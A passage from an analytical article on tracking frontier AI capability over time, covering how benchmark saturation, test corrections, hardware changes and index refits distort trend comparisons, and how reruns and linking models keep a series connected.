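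An evaluator who expects steady progress can use the same chart with the old trend line as the baseline, so that only progress beyond the trend accumulates. With the distances in the AECI table above and a standard error of about 2 points, Mythos Preview brings the sum to 2.4. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 add almost nothing, and Mythos 5 takes it to about 4.8, past the limit, on 9 June. The alarm comes five months before Anthropic changed its interpretation, but a one-time jump would have set it off just as a change of slope would. The old line also has some error, which affects every distance in the same direction and makes false alarms more common than in theory.

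### What breaks a fixed baseline

All these methods assume that the test stays the same, but current tests rarely do, because models become too good at them. Anthropic removed Cybench from its cyber tests by May 2026 and CyberGym by July, because the best models had nearly reached the maximum score on both. In May, Anthropic added ExploitBench, in which a model must build working attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Opus 4.8 averaged 5.45 out of 16 points when prompted to keep trying, and Mythos Preview averaged 9.90. By November, thezvi described the benchmark as essentially saturated.

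In April, few of Anthropic's benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's capability precisely, so its score on the index had wider error bars than those of earlier models. An acceleration is therefore hardest to measure in the newest models, where detecting it matters most.

Test-makers also correct their tests. In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced FrontierMath with a second version after finding errors that affected 42% of the problems. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February and stopped treating it as a useful measure of coding ability. Of the 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% (about 82) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so the faulty checks may explain part of the apparent levelling-off of scores near the top. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which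 raises scores.

METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and in March it corrected its estimates, lowering those for recent models by up to 20%. Because the correction mainly affected recent models, it also changed the trend. On the January figures, the time horizon doubled every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. If only Opus 4.5's estimate had dropped, by the full 20%, the doubling time would be 130 days.

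A change in hardware can distort the comparison just as much. One of Anthropic's research tasks measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. In June, Anthropic discovered that it had been running the task on whatever type of processor was available, so the measured speed-ups depended partly on the machine. It then reran ten models on the same type of processor, with about 30 attempts each. The table shows five of those models.

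| Model | Published speed-up | Speed-up on rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 16.5× | 16.5× |
| Opus 4.6 | 30.1× | 30.8× |
| Mythos Preview | 42.4× | 60.8× |
| Opus 4.7 | 34.8× | 50.7× |
| Mythos 5 | | 69.6× |

Without the reruns, Anthropic would have compared Mythos 5's 69.6× with the published 42.4× for Mythos Preview, a gain of 64%. Compared with the rerun, the gain is 14%. The error also had the opposite effect on an earlier comparison, since the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was 41% on the published values and 98% on the reruns. (Even the published value is uncertain. Anthropic's April card gave 51.9× for Mythos Preview.)

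Refitting a capability index causes a similar problem. Between July and September, Anthropic's estimate for Mythos 5 fell from 161.3 to 159.5 and its estimate for Opus 5 from 162.1 to 160.7. Anthropic notes that such shifts are well within the error bars, but they are large compared with the gains between versions. Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points above Mythos 5 in the September fit but only 0.7 above the score Anthropic published for Mythos 5 in July, so a reader who built the series from old system cards would miss most of the gain.

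The rule for which models are included can also change. In July, Anthropic excluded Opus 5 from the slope ratio as a non-frontier model, although its score was nominally the highest Anthropic had measured. In September, Anthropic described Opus 5 as its previous frontier model.

### Keeping the series connected

Rerunning old models is the most reliable remedy, but outsiders can't do it once the developer has withdrawn a model. Anthropic's June reruns went back to Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic also recalculates the index scores of earlier models whenever it adds new ones, and publishes some of the revised scores beside the latest. Readers can then compare models within one fit, as long as they ignore the figures in older cards.

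An evaluator who has to replace a test can link the old and new versions by running some models on both. For example, R&D World lists Terminal-Bench scores of 82.0 for Mythos Preview on version 2.0 and 74.6 for Opus 4.8 on version 2.1, an apparent gap of 7.4 points. GPT-5.5 scored 82.7 on version 2.0 and 78.2 on version 2.1, so the newer version appears to be about 4.5 points harder. Adjusting for that reduces the gap to about 3 points. Different test software may account for some of the difference, and a link based on one model includes all the noise in that model's scores.

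One linking model is also too few because a change of test may not affect all models equally. In METR's comparison of two software platforms, results differed by about 0.3 doublings for o3 and 0.6 for GPT-4o. Using o3's difference to correct GPT-4o's result would leave an error of about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at METR's fastest rate. Testing several linking models across the range of capability would show whether the shift is constant.

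Adding a harder version of an existing test can extend a series. By July, the task of speeding up language-model training no longer distinguished Mythos 5 from Opus 5, which scored 69.6× and 68.5×. Anthropic added a version that starts from already well-optimised code, on which Mythos 5 reached 8.4× and Opus 5 reached 14.2×. Because both models took both versions, researchers can still use the original to compare them with Opus 4 and can use the harder one to measure their successors.

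Developers have to introduce a new test before the old one saturates, because only models that score below the maximum on both can link the two versions. ExploitBench lasted from May to November. That was less time than it took for a doubled rate after Mythos Preview to become reasonably detectable on Anthropic's index.
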